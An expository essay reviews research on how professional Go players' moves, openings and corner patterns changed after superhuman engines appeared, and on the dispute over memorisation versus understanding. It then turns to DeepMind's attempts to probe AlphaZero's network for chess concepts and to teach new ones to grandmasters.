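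Choi and colleagues tested whether players had improved by making fewer errors. They counted a move as an error if it left the player's win rate at least 10 percentage points lower than after his previous move. After the release, players made 0.055 fewer errors per game in their first 15 moves, or about one fewer every 18 games. The largest single drop in win rate shrank by 1.43 percentage points.

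The sums don't support the researchers' view that these two changes are the main route to better play. A gain of 0.756 percentage points on each of 15 moves adds up to 11.3 points, and the smaller worst mistake accounts for at most about an eighth of that. The fraction is rough because the two measures are defined slightly differently, but most of the gain must have come from already decent moves becoming slightly better. In the opening, at least, professionals seem to have reduced the small losses that Egri-Nagy and Törmänen thought were so hard to learn from.

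The revised study adds two pieces of evidence that the engine was responsible. First, players chose Leela Zero's top move more often than before, and the increase was larger among the young. The gap between the age groups was 3.1 percentage points for the top move but only 1.8 for the top five, which suggests that they were learning the recommended move itself. Second, professionals did not improve in 2015, when a new version of Crazy Stone, a much weaker program, came out, so having a program always available to practise against was not enough.

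### Seventy years of professional moves

In 2023 Shin, Kim and colleagues extended the record back to 1950 in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. The earlier five-year window was too short to show how unusual the change was. They rated more than 5.8 million moves, this time with KataGo, using 10,000 simulated continuations for each. They stopped at move 60 because their earlier work had found that most of the learning happened before that point, so one could object that players learned little beyond openings.

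Their Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the gap. If KataGo's choice gives a player a 53 per cent chance of winning and the player's own move gives 49 per cent, the index is 100 − (53 − 49) = 96. A move that matches the engine's choice scores 100, as about 40 per cent of the moves did.

From 1950 to 2016 the index barely rose. The first ten moves improved slightly in the 1980s and then got worse, possibly because players had found better openings without realising how good those openings were. The index began to climb in 2016 and 2017, and the average move scored about 0.6 percentage points higher after superhuman engines arrived than before. Professionals had shared their knowledge in books and newspapers, and later online, for most of those 66 years without a similar improvement.

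The second measure, the Novelty Index, can be calculated without an engine. It is 60 minus the number of the first move that creates a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves have occurred together in an earlier game but the tenth makes the sequence new, the index is 60 − 10 = 50. As the database grows, players should find it harder to create a new sequence early in the game, and for decades the index drifted down as expected, but it jumped after 2016 and 2017.

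The team then asked whether new moves had become better moves. Their regression allows for the player and the move number, and gives these averages relative to a familiar move from before the engines:

| | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar move | 0 | +0.60 |
| New move | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before superhuman engines, professionals' new moves were about 0.6 percentage points worse than their familiar ones. Afterwards, the gap was only 0.1 points. New moves improved by 1.11 points in all, almost twice as much as familiar ones.

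The study's title attributes more of the improvement to novelty than these numbers support. Only one move in each game is the first to depart from known play, out of up to 60 in the sample, so its extra improvement of 0.51 adds less than 0.01 to the average across those moves. A new move may lead to positions that suit the player better later, but the regression doesn't measure that. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

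### When the teacher marks the exam

These studies share a weakness because they used engines to evaluate the moves of players who had learned from engines. South Korea's national team trained with Leela Zero, the same engine that the two 2021 studies used to evaluate moves.

Suppose Leela Zero overrates a corner move. It estimates the player's chance of winning at 54 per cent after this move and 51 per cent after the traditional one, when the correct figures are 50 and 52. A professional who switches to the engine's move scores 3 percentage points higher by Leela Zero's estimate, but his actual chance of winning falls by 2 points. A rival who has found the flaw and keeps playing the traditional move gets the lower score.

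Shin, Kim and Kim deal with this by limiting what they claim. In a footnote, they define the optimal move as the best one the engine can find, not the true best. They set out to measure whether people come to play more like a much stronger player. The result holds for that question, but it doesn't establish that the players got better.

The usual defence of using an engine to grade professionals' moves is that it reliably beats them, so it must be right far more often than wrong when it disagrees with them. Its occasional errors are unlikely to produce an average rise in measured quality across hundreds of thousands of moves, though a mistaken preference in one very popular opening could explain some of it.

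Both Leela Zero and KataGo rate professionals' moves as better after public engines arrived, even though the two engines have different networks and evaluate some positions differently. Players can't have learned the moves they made in 2018 from KataGo, because it did not exist until 2019. The two engines may still share some mistakes.

Game results provide a check that doesn't depend on an engine's evaluations. Choi and colleagues found that younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 per cent from 2017 to 2019. The younger players had also gained more by Leela Zero's measure, so this rise is consistent with the measure tracking real strength. But the researchers fixed the age groups as of February 2017, so the younger group was also maturing while the older one aged. Allowing for rank and other differences reduces the rise from 5.4 percentage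 points to 2.4, and better opening moves account for only about a fifth of that.

The working paper also shows how much a better opening helps against a human opponent. If one of two evenly matched players has a move quality one percentage point higher in the first 30 moves, his chance of winning rises from 50 to about 53 per cent. The average improvement of 0.756 percentage points would therefore raise a player's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved. Adding up the improvement over the player's 15 moves on Leela Zero's scale gives 11 percentage points. That figure is higher because Leela Zero's win rates are based on self-play and don't allow for the later mistakes that undo much of a human player's early lead.

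Even so, the association supports using Leela Zero as a judge, because players win more often when it rates their openings higher. But the association can't show how much the whole profession has improved, since every game between two professionals produces one winner and one loser. Measuring that would require games in which professionals of 2015 and 2019 played the same unchanging opponent, and none of these studies had such games.

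### Four centuries of first moves

Counting openings is a way to measure change without deciding which openings are good. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyses 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. Beheim turned and mirrored the boards so that the first move always fell in the top right, then looked at the first two moves. The rules allow 16,902 such pairs. Players in the database used 256 of them, and eight make up 90 per cent of the games.

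He measured variety with a formula from information theory, where *pᵢ* is the share of games that begin with opening *i*:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The result, *D*, is an effective number of openings. If players use four openings equally often, *D* is 4. If they use one of the four in 97 per cent of games and each of the others in 1 per cent, *D* is 1.2. For the whole database, *D* is 11.1.

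To measure how fast openings changed, Beheim compared the shares in one period, *pᵢ*, with those in the next, *qᵢ*, using their average *mᵢ*:

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The measure is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if players abandon every old opening for new ones. If two openings go from equal shares to 75 and 25 per cent within a year, it is about 0.05.

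The divergence spiked in 2018 and by the most recent years had returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Variety had reached a low point in 2012, before the engines arrived, and rose moderately when they did. Beheim calls the change incremental. Young professionals in Japan had transformed the opening far more thoroughly in the 1930s, and in one period before 1945 variety, measured as an effective number, was almost 26.

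The effect is modest partly because engines trained without human games also begin in the corners, on many of the points people already favoured, so players had little to change in their first two moves.

A count of the first two moves can't include the early 3-3 invasion, however, because a player needs an opponent's corner stone to invade under. Beheim partly fills this gap by also examining moves three to five, which show a similar spike and recovery. He also compared whole 50-move openings by counting the moves he would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into another. On a map based on these distances, games after AlphaGo spread a little around the existing clusters but form no new ones. Such a map shows the broad type of opening, and a new sequence in one corner can easily go unnoticed on it.

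### More new games from fewer corner patterns

Corner play changed much more. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in the corner where fighting first broke out. The most common pattern of the engine years was almost absent before 2017 and then reached 18.7 per cent. Four of the top five had previously been rare.

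For about 15 years, professionals' four most popular corner patterns together made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total. Their share then rose to 37 per cent. The sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, which gives common patterns more weight, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. That is equivalent to going from about 200 equally popular patterns (200 × 0.005² = 0.005) to about 20 (20 × 0.05² = 0.05).

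The Novelty Index jumped even as professionals were agreeing on corner patterns, because it follows the sequence of moves on the whole board, and games as a whole departed from known sequences sooner. Players can use the same popular pattern in one corner and still produce a new game by combining it with different stones elsewhere or playing it at a different moment.

The best players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of the patterns that the top tenth of professionals started, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. The researchers suggest that an engine's unexplained moves are useful only to players strong enough to understand them. But top players may also simply spend more hours with an engine and copy more. Although the best players used more of the new patterns, the study of move quality found slightly larger gains among weaker professionals,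 perhaps because the best players had less room to improve.

Choi and colleagues also found that players now spent less of their thinking time on corner patterns, which they had already studied at home, and more on the later stages of the game.

### Months for copying, years for judgement

Players began copying moves from the Master games within about three months, before they had an engine like Leela Zero to consult, so seeing a move win was enough to make someone try it. Widespread copying took longer. The leading corner pattern rose from almost nothing to nearly a fifth of the total in the first few years after 2017. Most of that rise came soon after public engines appeared, but the yearly figures are too coarse to date it in months.

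Opening theory as a whole changed fastest in 2018, about two years after the Lee match and within 14 months of Leela Zero's release. The pace was back to normal by the early 2020s, but players kept using the new corner patterns, which were still dominant in 2021. Cerioli and colleagues find that how strongly the areas of the board depend on each other followed a similar course. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then levelled off at a high value.

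Average move quality was slowest to change. It hardly improved in the 19 months after Lee's defeat, even though professionals were already trying AlphaGo's ideas. It clearly improved within about five months of Leela Zero's release. By the end of 2019, after 26 months with public engines of that strength, professionals had closed roughly half of the gap that Leela Zero's analysis had shown in their first 30 moves.

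## Understanding or memorised openings: the dispute over what players learned

Professionals play the opening better than they did before 2017, as measured by an engine. A player who has memorised the engine's moves scores just as well as one who could explain them, so the improvement alone doesn't show what players learned.

A graph from the 2023 study by Shin and colleagues led some readers to overestimate how much professional players had improved since AlphaGo. It shows the average Decision Quality Index with a narrow band around it, which indicates how precisely the researchers know the average. When the graph circulated online, these readers mistook the band for the range of professional players and concluded that the weakest professionals were now better than the strongest had been before AlphaGo.

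Suppose 1,000 professionals have an average score of 96, and about two thirds of them score between 95 and 97. The average is uncertain by only about 0.03, so the uncertainty band around it is far narrower than the spread of the players' scores. If the average then rises by 0.6, as it did in the study, the new band lies well above the old one, but about 27 per cent of the earlier players would still score higher than a typical player of the new period.

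### The case for memorisation

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a September 2025 essay by a competitive Go player, uses the same study to argue that professionals have hardly improved. Shin and colleagues stopped at move 60 because they had found little learning after that, and the essayist takes this as the main result. A game played to the end lasts about 240 moves, and the first 60 rarely decide it. In a typical tournament game, the essayist makes no more than five to ten real decisions in those 60 moves and plays the rest from memory. Professionals who understood the engine's moves should also play better once they have to think for themselves. They apparently don't, so the essayist concludes that they have mostly copied the engine.

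Shin and colleagues had considered this explanation. They looked at moves played when memorised knowledge should have run out: after a player departs from the engine's first choice, after the move that makes the game differ from all earlier ones, and towards the end of the 60 moves. Move quality had improved in all three cases. They attributed about 40 per cent of the improvement to moves that players could have memorised from an engine, and the other 60 per cent to moves that differed from the engine's choice.

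The essayist replies that Go players memorise corners, not whole boards. In chess the entire position matters to the next move, so a new move can leave both players in a position they haven't prepared. But in the opening of a Go game, the stones in one corner barely affect those in another. If players know 20 sequences for each corner, they can combine them into 160,000 different boards without playing an unfamiliar move.

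Games therefore reach new whole-board positions very early. By move 21, about 99 per cent have reached a position that is not in the study's database. The essayist describes a practice game that had reached a position not found in a database of 80,000 games by move 7, although both players were still following sequences they knew by heart at move 36.

A move that differs from the engine's first choice is no better evidence that a player has stopped relying on memory. Early in the game, an engine often rates more than ten moves as almost equal, and professionals know many of them. A player who chooses the fifth-best may have memorised that one too, and so may the opponent. Some of the 60 per cent could therefore also come from memory.

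This undermines the tests meant to rule out memorisation, but it doesn't show that memorisation explains the improvement. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an average gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to 18 points. If the whole gain came from the five to ten real decisions, each would have to be about 2 to 4 points better. That is plausible, since professionals often lost that much on a single move before engines were publicly available. The same total could equally come from small gains on memorised moves.

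The essay also puts the end of the improvement too early. Shin, Kim and Kim found improvement up to about move 100, and the younger players in the study by Choi and colleagues kept most of their lead until about move 120. By then professionals are usually well into the middle game and have few memorised sequences left to use. A sceptic can answer that a good memorised opening may lead to positions that are easier to play for a while, but this is a weaker claim than saying that players improved only where they could copy.

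### Feeling that one has understood

The essayist also has evidence from reviewing games, starting in 2020, for an online Go school whose practice league had no ratings or prizes. Even so, about half the students seem to have consulted an engine during at least one game, and one in ten did it regularly. Several confessed and agreed to talk about it.

Most of the players who cheated had not planned to. They got stuck on an annoying move, and the engine was already running on a second screen. Others were afraid of looking weak in front of the school, and some allowed themselves only moves that lost less than a fixed number of points. All of them said they had stayed in control of their play and were still thinking and improving for themselves.

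An acquaintance of the essayist, once weaker than some of the essayist's students, had reached the highest rank on a Go server. He credited the engine and explained in detail how he studied with it. The essayist looked through his games and found that he appeared to have used the engine during every one.

Hindsight probably accounts for much of this confidence. Once a player has seen the engine's move, it starts to look natural, and she can't easily tell whether she would have found it herself. Mathematics students have the same trouble with proofs, because following each step feels like progress but is much easier than producing the proof. The player would find out in her next game without an engine, but the students who kept an engine open never had to play without one.

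The evidence has limits. The players were amateurs who copied moves during play, which is different from a professional reviewing a game afterwards. The interviews recorded what students believed they had learned, but didn't measure whether they had become stronger. The teaching evidence and the statistical argument also come from the same person, so they are not independent.

Hindsight can also affect honest study. The essayist fights the temptation to stop thinking whenever the engine is on, but knows some players who have clearly become stronger with its help. It is still unclear what they do differently.

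### Why the later moves might not improve

Players may understand the engine's opening ideas and still play no better at move 150. If Choi and colleagues are right, players can learn the most from an engine about the opening. Later fights depend more on calculation, and learning that a wall is worth little without open space in front of it doesn't help a player calculate a race between two surrounded groups any further ahead.

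Fairbairn points out that even before engines existed, players copied moves first and understood them later. So we can't tell from players copying a move in 2018 whether they understood it by 2021. Unlike an engine, however, a human inventor could usually tell other players what the move was for.

Later moves are also harder to measure. The two early studies measured mistakes in win rate, which the essayist shows is an uneven scale. On an empty board, the essayist's home computer gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 and 44 per cent with 6.5, so a one-point change in komi shifts the win rate by 16 percentage points. The table applies a smooth curve of the same steepness to players with different leads.

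| Lead before the mistake | Win rate before | Win rate after losing one point | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| 5 points | 96% | 93% | 3 |
| 10 points | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.1 |

Many games are one-sided by the middle, so if players have learned to avoid a one-point mistake at that stage, the gain may hardly show. The essayist considers this problem minor when researchers compare moves from the same stage of the game, as the Korean study did. It is minor for judging the direction of a change, but a real improvement could still be too small to detect. In a close endgame, avoiding the same mistake can look like a large gain, because a single point can decide the result. Researchers could avoid both distortions by counting lost points, and only in games that are still close.

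The unchanged quality of later moves may even count against the sceptics. Chess players who memorise an opening without understanding it often make mistakes soon after their preparation ends. Go professionals now reach the middle game from openings they did not grow up with, so if they had merely copied these openings, one might expect their next moves to get worse. Yet Shin, Kim and Kim found those moves no worse than before AlphaGo. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the positions have become harder.

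### More unresolved positions

Cerioli and colleagues offer some evidence that they have. Cerioli and colleagues measure what they call strategic tension, which is high when many parts of the board depend on one another. Their trial-stone method shows which areas tend to change ownership together. From this they build a network that links groups of stones with each other and with contested zones, the empty areas that KataGo doesn't clearly assign to either player. The strength of the link between *i* and *j* is:

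$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L} \times \left|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\right| \times \frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

The first factor weakens the link as the distance *d* between the two areas grows. The range *L* shrinks as the board fills, because late fights are more local. The middle factor is the absolute value of the average product of the ownership shifts. *E* gives more weight to groups close to capture when the link joins two groups, and to larger zones when it joins a group to a zone.

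The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these links, a number that reflects how strongly a disturbance can spread and build up through the network. Three links of strength 1 give a tension of 1 if they join six areas into separate pairs, but 2 if they join three areas in a triangle, because a change in any area can then reach both of the others and come back.

The researchers took about 150 professional games from each four-year period between 1980 and 2026, averaged the tension at each move, and added up the averages over the first 200 moves. The total was fairly level until 2007 and began to climb after 2008, well before its peak in 2016 to 2019. At the height of the middle game, Leela Zero's games had only slightly more tension than professional games since 2016.

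High tension alone is not a sign of skill. Near-beginners create more of it than a program that plays at random, because they fight at close range and leave many weak groups. Tension falls steadily as amateurs become stronger. To tell these cases apart, the researchers also looked at the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones. Beginners play close to the previous move and capture many stones, while random moves scatter across the board. Modern professionals are close to the strong engines on both measures, and moved closer mainly by capturing more stones.

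The rise began in 2008, which makes it hard to attribute to engines. Even if AlphaGo caused the later jump, it can't explain the first eight years. Cerioli and colleagues point to Crazy Stone, a program from around 2006 that was among the first to search Go positions with large numbers of simulated games. But Crazy Stone was still at amateur level, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement among professionals when a stronger version came out in 2015. The games may also have changed for other reasons. The sample mixes Japanese title matches with international cups, all of which began after 1980, and a growing share of more combative players could have raised the average.

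Copying could also raise the tension. AlphaGo's shorter version of the 3-3 invasion leaves the corner slightly unsettled, so later moves nearby will affect it. A player who has memorised the sequence leaves the corner in the same state without knowing why. A rise in tension therefore doesn't show that players understood what they were doing.

Playing well in the resulting positions is harder to copy. Professionals' later moves were no worse in the years when tension peaked, which would be an achievement if tense positions are harder to play. Cerioli and colleagues find that in balanced positions, people make more errors as fights accumulate through the late middle game, while engines' error rate seems to stay low. This suggests that tense positions are harder for people, although the number of moves already played may also matter. The move-quality study also used different games and a different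 engine from Cerioli and colleagues. A better check would compare the same players' mistakes in tense and calm positions at the same move number.

### What professionals say

Michelle Kim interviewed several Korean players about their work with engines for *MIT Technology Review* in February 2026. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reproduces most of her article. Shin Jin-seo goes through KataGo's recommended moves every morning, rearranging the stones to work out what the moves are for. "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," he told her. He also said he has to follow its directions to some extent.

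Shin still does not understand all of the engine's moves, and neither does Kim Chae-young, one of the world's top female players. She told the magazine that KataGo seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". When engines arrived, she needed time to give up what she had learned, because the intuition she had built up over the years turned out to be wrong. She now gains a new "gut feeling" from the engine more than a set of reasons.

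Her description doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute. A memorised sequence is useful only where it occurs, but an intuition formed from thousands of engine games might help her find good moves in positions she has never seen. She would then pass the prediction test even if she couldn't explain the moves. Learning from examples might also explain why progress came with public engines, which gave players far more examples than AlphaGo's published games had. Old rules of thumb, such as saving the 3-3 invasion for later, could have been holding players back, and seeing enough counterexamples may have led them to follow those rules less strictly without adopting new ones.

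Nam Chi-hyung, who teaches Go at Myongji University, is closer to the sceptics. She told the magazine that even the best players can imitate the engine but haven't worked out the general principles behind its moves. Lee Sedol objects to the imitation. He learned Go as an art, and thinks it stops being one when players copy from an "answer key". The commentator Park Jeong-sang says that players have dropped basic moves that everyone once considered common sense. None of them denies that professionals understand some of the engine's moves. Baker and Fan had a good reason for the new 3-3 sequence in 2017, and a player can know many such reasons without a general theory that connects them.

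To show how far the imitation goes, Griffin also cites a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, in which Shin's moves matched an engine's choice 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent for all players. In a 240-move game he makes 120 moves, so the difference is about 11 matches. If all of them fell within his first 30 moves, he would have to agree with the engine there far more often than his colleagues, who know the same openings. Some of the extra matches therefore probably come later, where he can't have memorised the position. But an exceptionally strong player would agree with an engine more often than others even if he had never studied with one.

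The article suggests that engines have narrowed the gap between players because everyone can now perfect their openings. Matovic (2026) shared it in *Article*, on a forum for chess programmers, where another member, Uri Blass, pointed out that this assumes everyone has an equally good memory. If top players can remember more moves from the same amount of study, they should keep an advantage even in the opening. Choi and colleagues found slightly larger gains among weaker professionals, so their results at least don't suggest that memory widened the gap.

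Kim Chae-young also saw, when she analysed games with the engine, that the best male players made mistakes, a lesson she didn't need to memorise. These players had once seemed invincible to her, and she says that seeing their mistakes broke a psychological barrier. This might help her to challenge a doubtful move in a real game, although she would have to spot the move without the engine.

Lee, who once beat AlphaGo, has no doubt that Shin, now the best player, is much stronger than he is. In September 2026 he called the difference between them "heaven and earth", according to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*. But Shin is younger and exceptionally talented, and Lee retired in 2019, so the difference doesn't measure what engines have taught the profession.

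### Leaving the known sequence

Researchers could settle much of the dispute with games that already exist. They would look for corners in which one player follows a popular engine sequence and the opponent then plays a different move. That move must be new in that corner, even if the rest of the board is familiar, because a player can still rely on a memorised corner sequence when the whole-board position is new. Researchers should also exclude the engine's main suggestions, which the player may have studied, and blunders that anyone could punish.

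KataGo would then measure how many points the player loses over the next ten moves in that part of the board. The researchers would do the same for games from before 2016, using the popular sequences of that time. These invented results show what each side should expect:

| Players | Points lost per move inside the sequence | Points lost per move after leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
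| Today, if they mostly memorised | 0.1 | 0.8 or more |
| Today, if they understood | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The new sequences may lead to harder positions than the old ones, so a player who understood them well could still lose 0.8 points a move, and the sceptics would appear to be right. To avoid this, the researchers would need an experiment in which everyone plays from the same positions.

To test whether players understand an engine's moves or have only memorised them, researchers could invent openings by placing a few stones in unusual spots, so that nobody has studied the positions before. One group of strong players would memorise the engine's best sequences, a second would spend the same time questioning the engine, and a third would study without an engine. A few weeks later, all three groups would play on from these positions without help, against replies they had not studied. In some positions,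 the researchers would also change stones elsewhere on the board so that the original sequence no longer worked.

If the second group then lost fewer points than the third, its players would have learned something from the engine that they could use in new positions. If the engine groups did better only in the positions they had studied, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. Players should also explain their moves, but only after playing them. The explanations should be scored separately, because Kim Chae-young, for example, might play very well but have little to write down.

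## AlphaZero and the attempt to teach grandmasters new chess concepts, 2017 to 2026

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) describe a small DeepMind experiment in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's solutions to one set of positions and then had to find its moves in another.

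### What grandmasters saw in AlphaZero's games

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and published ten of the wins. As with AlphaGo, outsiders could study the games but could not query the program. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, and Natasha Regan analysed its style in a 2019 book, *Game Changer*. Chess players noticed how it advanced its rook's pawn, sacrificed material without a quick return, and left enemy pieces with nowhere to go.

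The rook's pawns start at the edges of the board, on the a and h columns. Suppose Black's king has castled to g8 and stands behind pawns on f7, g6 and h7. If White advances a pawn from h2 to h6, it attacks g7, the only square by which the king could leave the back row. A white rook or queen that reaches that row may then give mate, so Black has to keep a piece back to guard against this.

A long-term sacrifice can have a similar purpose. If White gives up a pawn to shut a black bishop in behind its own pawns, Black is a pawn ahead but is effectively playing without the bishop. Older engines gave up material mostly when their search found what they would get in return. AlphaZero's network could rate shutting in the bishop as worth more than the pawn, even if White gained nothing concrete for twenty moves.

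Grandmasters already knew all these ideas, so they could explain many of the games in ordinary chess terms. The journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), suggests that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies an idea. It puts less weight on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. People learn which ideas belong in which positions and may not consider other ideas there.

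It is unclear how much AlphaZero changed top-level play. Schut and colleagues mention only preliminary work on whether players have adopted its ideas. Players could also analyze positions at home with Lc0, an open-source engine of the same type. A grandmaster who pushed his h-pawn in 2020 might have got the idea from AlphaZero's games, from Sadler and Regan, from Lc0, or from an opponent who had used it to beat him.

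Grandmasters and AlphaZero can also find the same move independently. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, made the Berlin defence fashionable before AlphaZero existed. In some training runs, AlphaZero came to prefer the same defence without having seen a human game. Anyone who looked only at games played after 2017 could mistake the defence's popularity for AlphaZero's influence. To measure that influence, researchers would have to date the rise of each idea closely, as others did for corner patterns in Go, and check whether it began before December 2017.

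### Human concepts inside the network

Kramnik also co-authored *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether AlphaZero's network represents anything that chess players would recognise.

AlphaZero's network processes the board in 20 layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer before. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer:

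$$g(z) = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_n z_n + b$$

Here *z₁* to *zₙ* are the activations, and the researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *g* is as close as possible to a human concept, such as the mobility score that the 2016 version of Stockfish gives a position. If a layer had only two activations, the best probe for mobility might be 3*z₁* − *z₂*, and activations of 4 and 2 would give a score of 10. Fitting the probe does not change the network.

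McGrath and colleagues trained their probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. The probes looked for the concepts in Stockfish's old formula and 116 concepts of the team's own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. A probe might succeed because the concept is easy to read from the board itself, or because any large network, even an untrained one, combines the input numbers in useful ways. So they also tried probes on the raw input and on the network before training, and checked whether probes on the trained network did better than both.

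"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" reports that probes could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. The probes usually did badly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. Their accuracy generally rose through roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off. But accuracy at predicting whether a player faces mate on the next move kept rising to the last layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead.

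The researchers also tried to predict the network's estimate of the result from the number of pieces on each side. By training step 128,000, the best weights for the knight, bishop, rook and queen were close to the values beginners learn. Material and space began to matter at about step 2,000. King safety, mobility and threats followed after step 8,000 but became important only from about step 32,000.

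Kramnik reached similar conclusions before he saw these measurements, by studying matches between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of its training. The version from step 16,000 lost all 100 games to the one from step 32,000, and he thought it misjudged material when several pieces came off the board. The step-32,000 version judged material well but underestimated attacks on its king, and it won only one of 100 games against the version from step 64,000. A grandmaster can therefore tell from an engine's games roughly what it has learned, at least when the engine is still learning things he already knows.

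A probe can find a concept that the network hardly uses. Stockfish's old formula has a term called imbalance, which adjusts each piece's value according to which other pieces are on the board. The probes could detect it in early layers but not in the last one, and it had almost no weight in AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result.

AlphaZero also settled on different openings when the researchers trained it again. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings in chess, Black can choose the Berlin defence, a knight move to f6, or push a pawn to a6. Many players consider the two equally good. These are the policy network's probabilities after four separate training runs:

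| Training run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

A player who had seen only the second network might conclude that the pawn move is a mistake and look for a reason. After seeing all four, the player would conclude that both moves are good and that each network came to prefer one of them by chance.

AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from those of human players. During training, the effective number of its first moves fell from 20, all equally likely, to about 7. In recorded human games, the effective number rose from about 1.3 before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century. But the human figures leave out beginners' games, whereas AlphaZero's start with random play.

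Human concepts explained less about the later layers. McGrath and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns of activations without starting from a concept, but could not interpret most of those they found in these layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found the same tendency in a different network of grandmaster strength. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold ideas that people lack, familiar ideas in a form that these methods can't detect, or just the routine calculations needed to choose a move.

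### Finding a concept that has no name

Schut and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2022 study, searched the later layers for new concepts. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can learn and then use on a new problem, and represented it in the network as a vector, a list of weights like those of a probe. Researchers using a probe know the concept and look for the weights, but Schut and colleagues had neither, so they used AlphaZero's search to find where the network might be using a concept.

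The search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers recorded the activations after each move of a preferred line, *zₜ⁺*, and of a rejected one, *zₜ⁻*. They then looked for the vector *v* that solves this problem:

$$\min \sum_i |v_i| \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every move } t$$

The product *v · z* measures how strongly the concept is present. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the rejected one. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum of the weights sets most of them to zero, which keeps irrelevant activations out of the concept. An all-zero vector also satisfies the condition as written, so a working version must require a minimum difference.

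Suppose there are three activations, and after one move they are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the preferred line and (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) in the rejected line. The required difference in score is 1. The smallest vector that achieves it is (2, 0, 0), which scores the lines 1.8 and 0.8. Using only the third activation would require a weight of −10. The second can't separate the lines because it is the same in both.

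One pair of lines would leave many possible vectors, so the researchers added further rejected lines that branch off after the first move, the second and so on. They began from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because any idea that explained the difference was probably one AlphaZero had learned late. Once they had a vector, they searched for other positions that met the same conditions and used them as puzzles.

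### Two filters

Most of these vectors were useless because they stood for familiar ideas or applied only to the position they came from. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn from each one. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the puzzles. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest.

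For comparison, the researchers trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less on the concept's puzzles than it had after training on such puzzles, so it had learned something from them that it did not learn from ordinary practice. The requirement that a concept be teachable in this way removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

But the students who had studied a concept's puzzles also did better on the random positions. So the puzzles may have helped as general training, perhaps because they were difficult, and not only because they shared one idea.

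The second filter was meant to remove ideas that people already have. In one late layer, activations from positions in AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, and those from grandmasters' games varied in 7,857. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in the human games and from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the human directions left a larger error, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

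The novelty test measures what the network represents when it processes human games, which is different from what grandmasters know. A grandmaster may understand a plan but rarely play it because opponents avoid the positions where it works. The puzzles tested this knowledge more directly, since the grandmasters first had to solve some without help.

### A queen for a pawn on h6

In one puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead. Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop goes back to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

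The only difference is the black pawn on h6. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a loss of three points on the usual count, and keeps developing pieces. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be losing if the pawn were not there.

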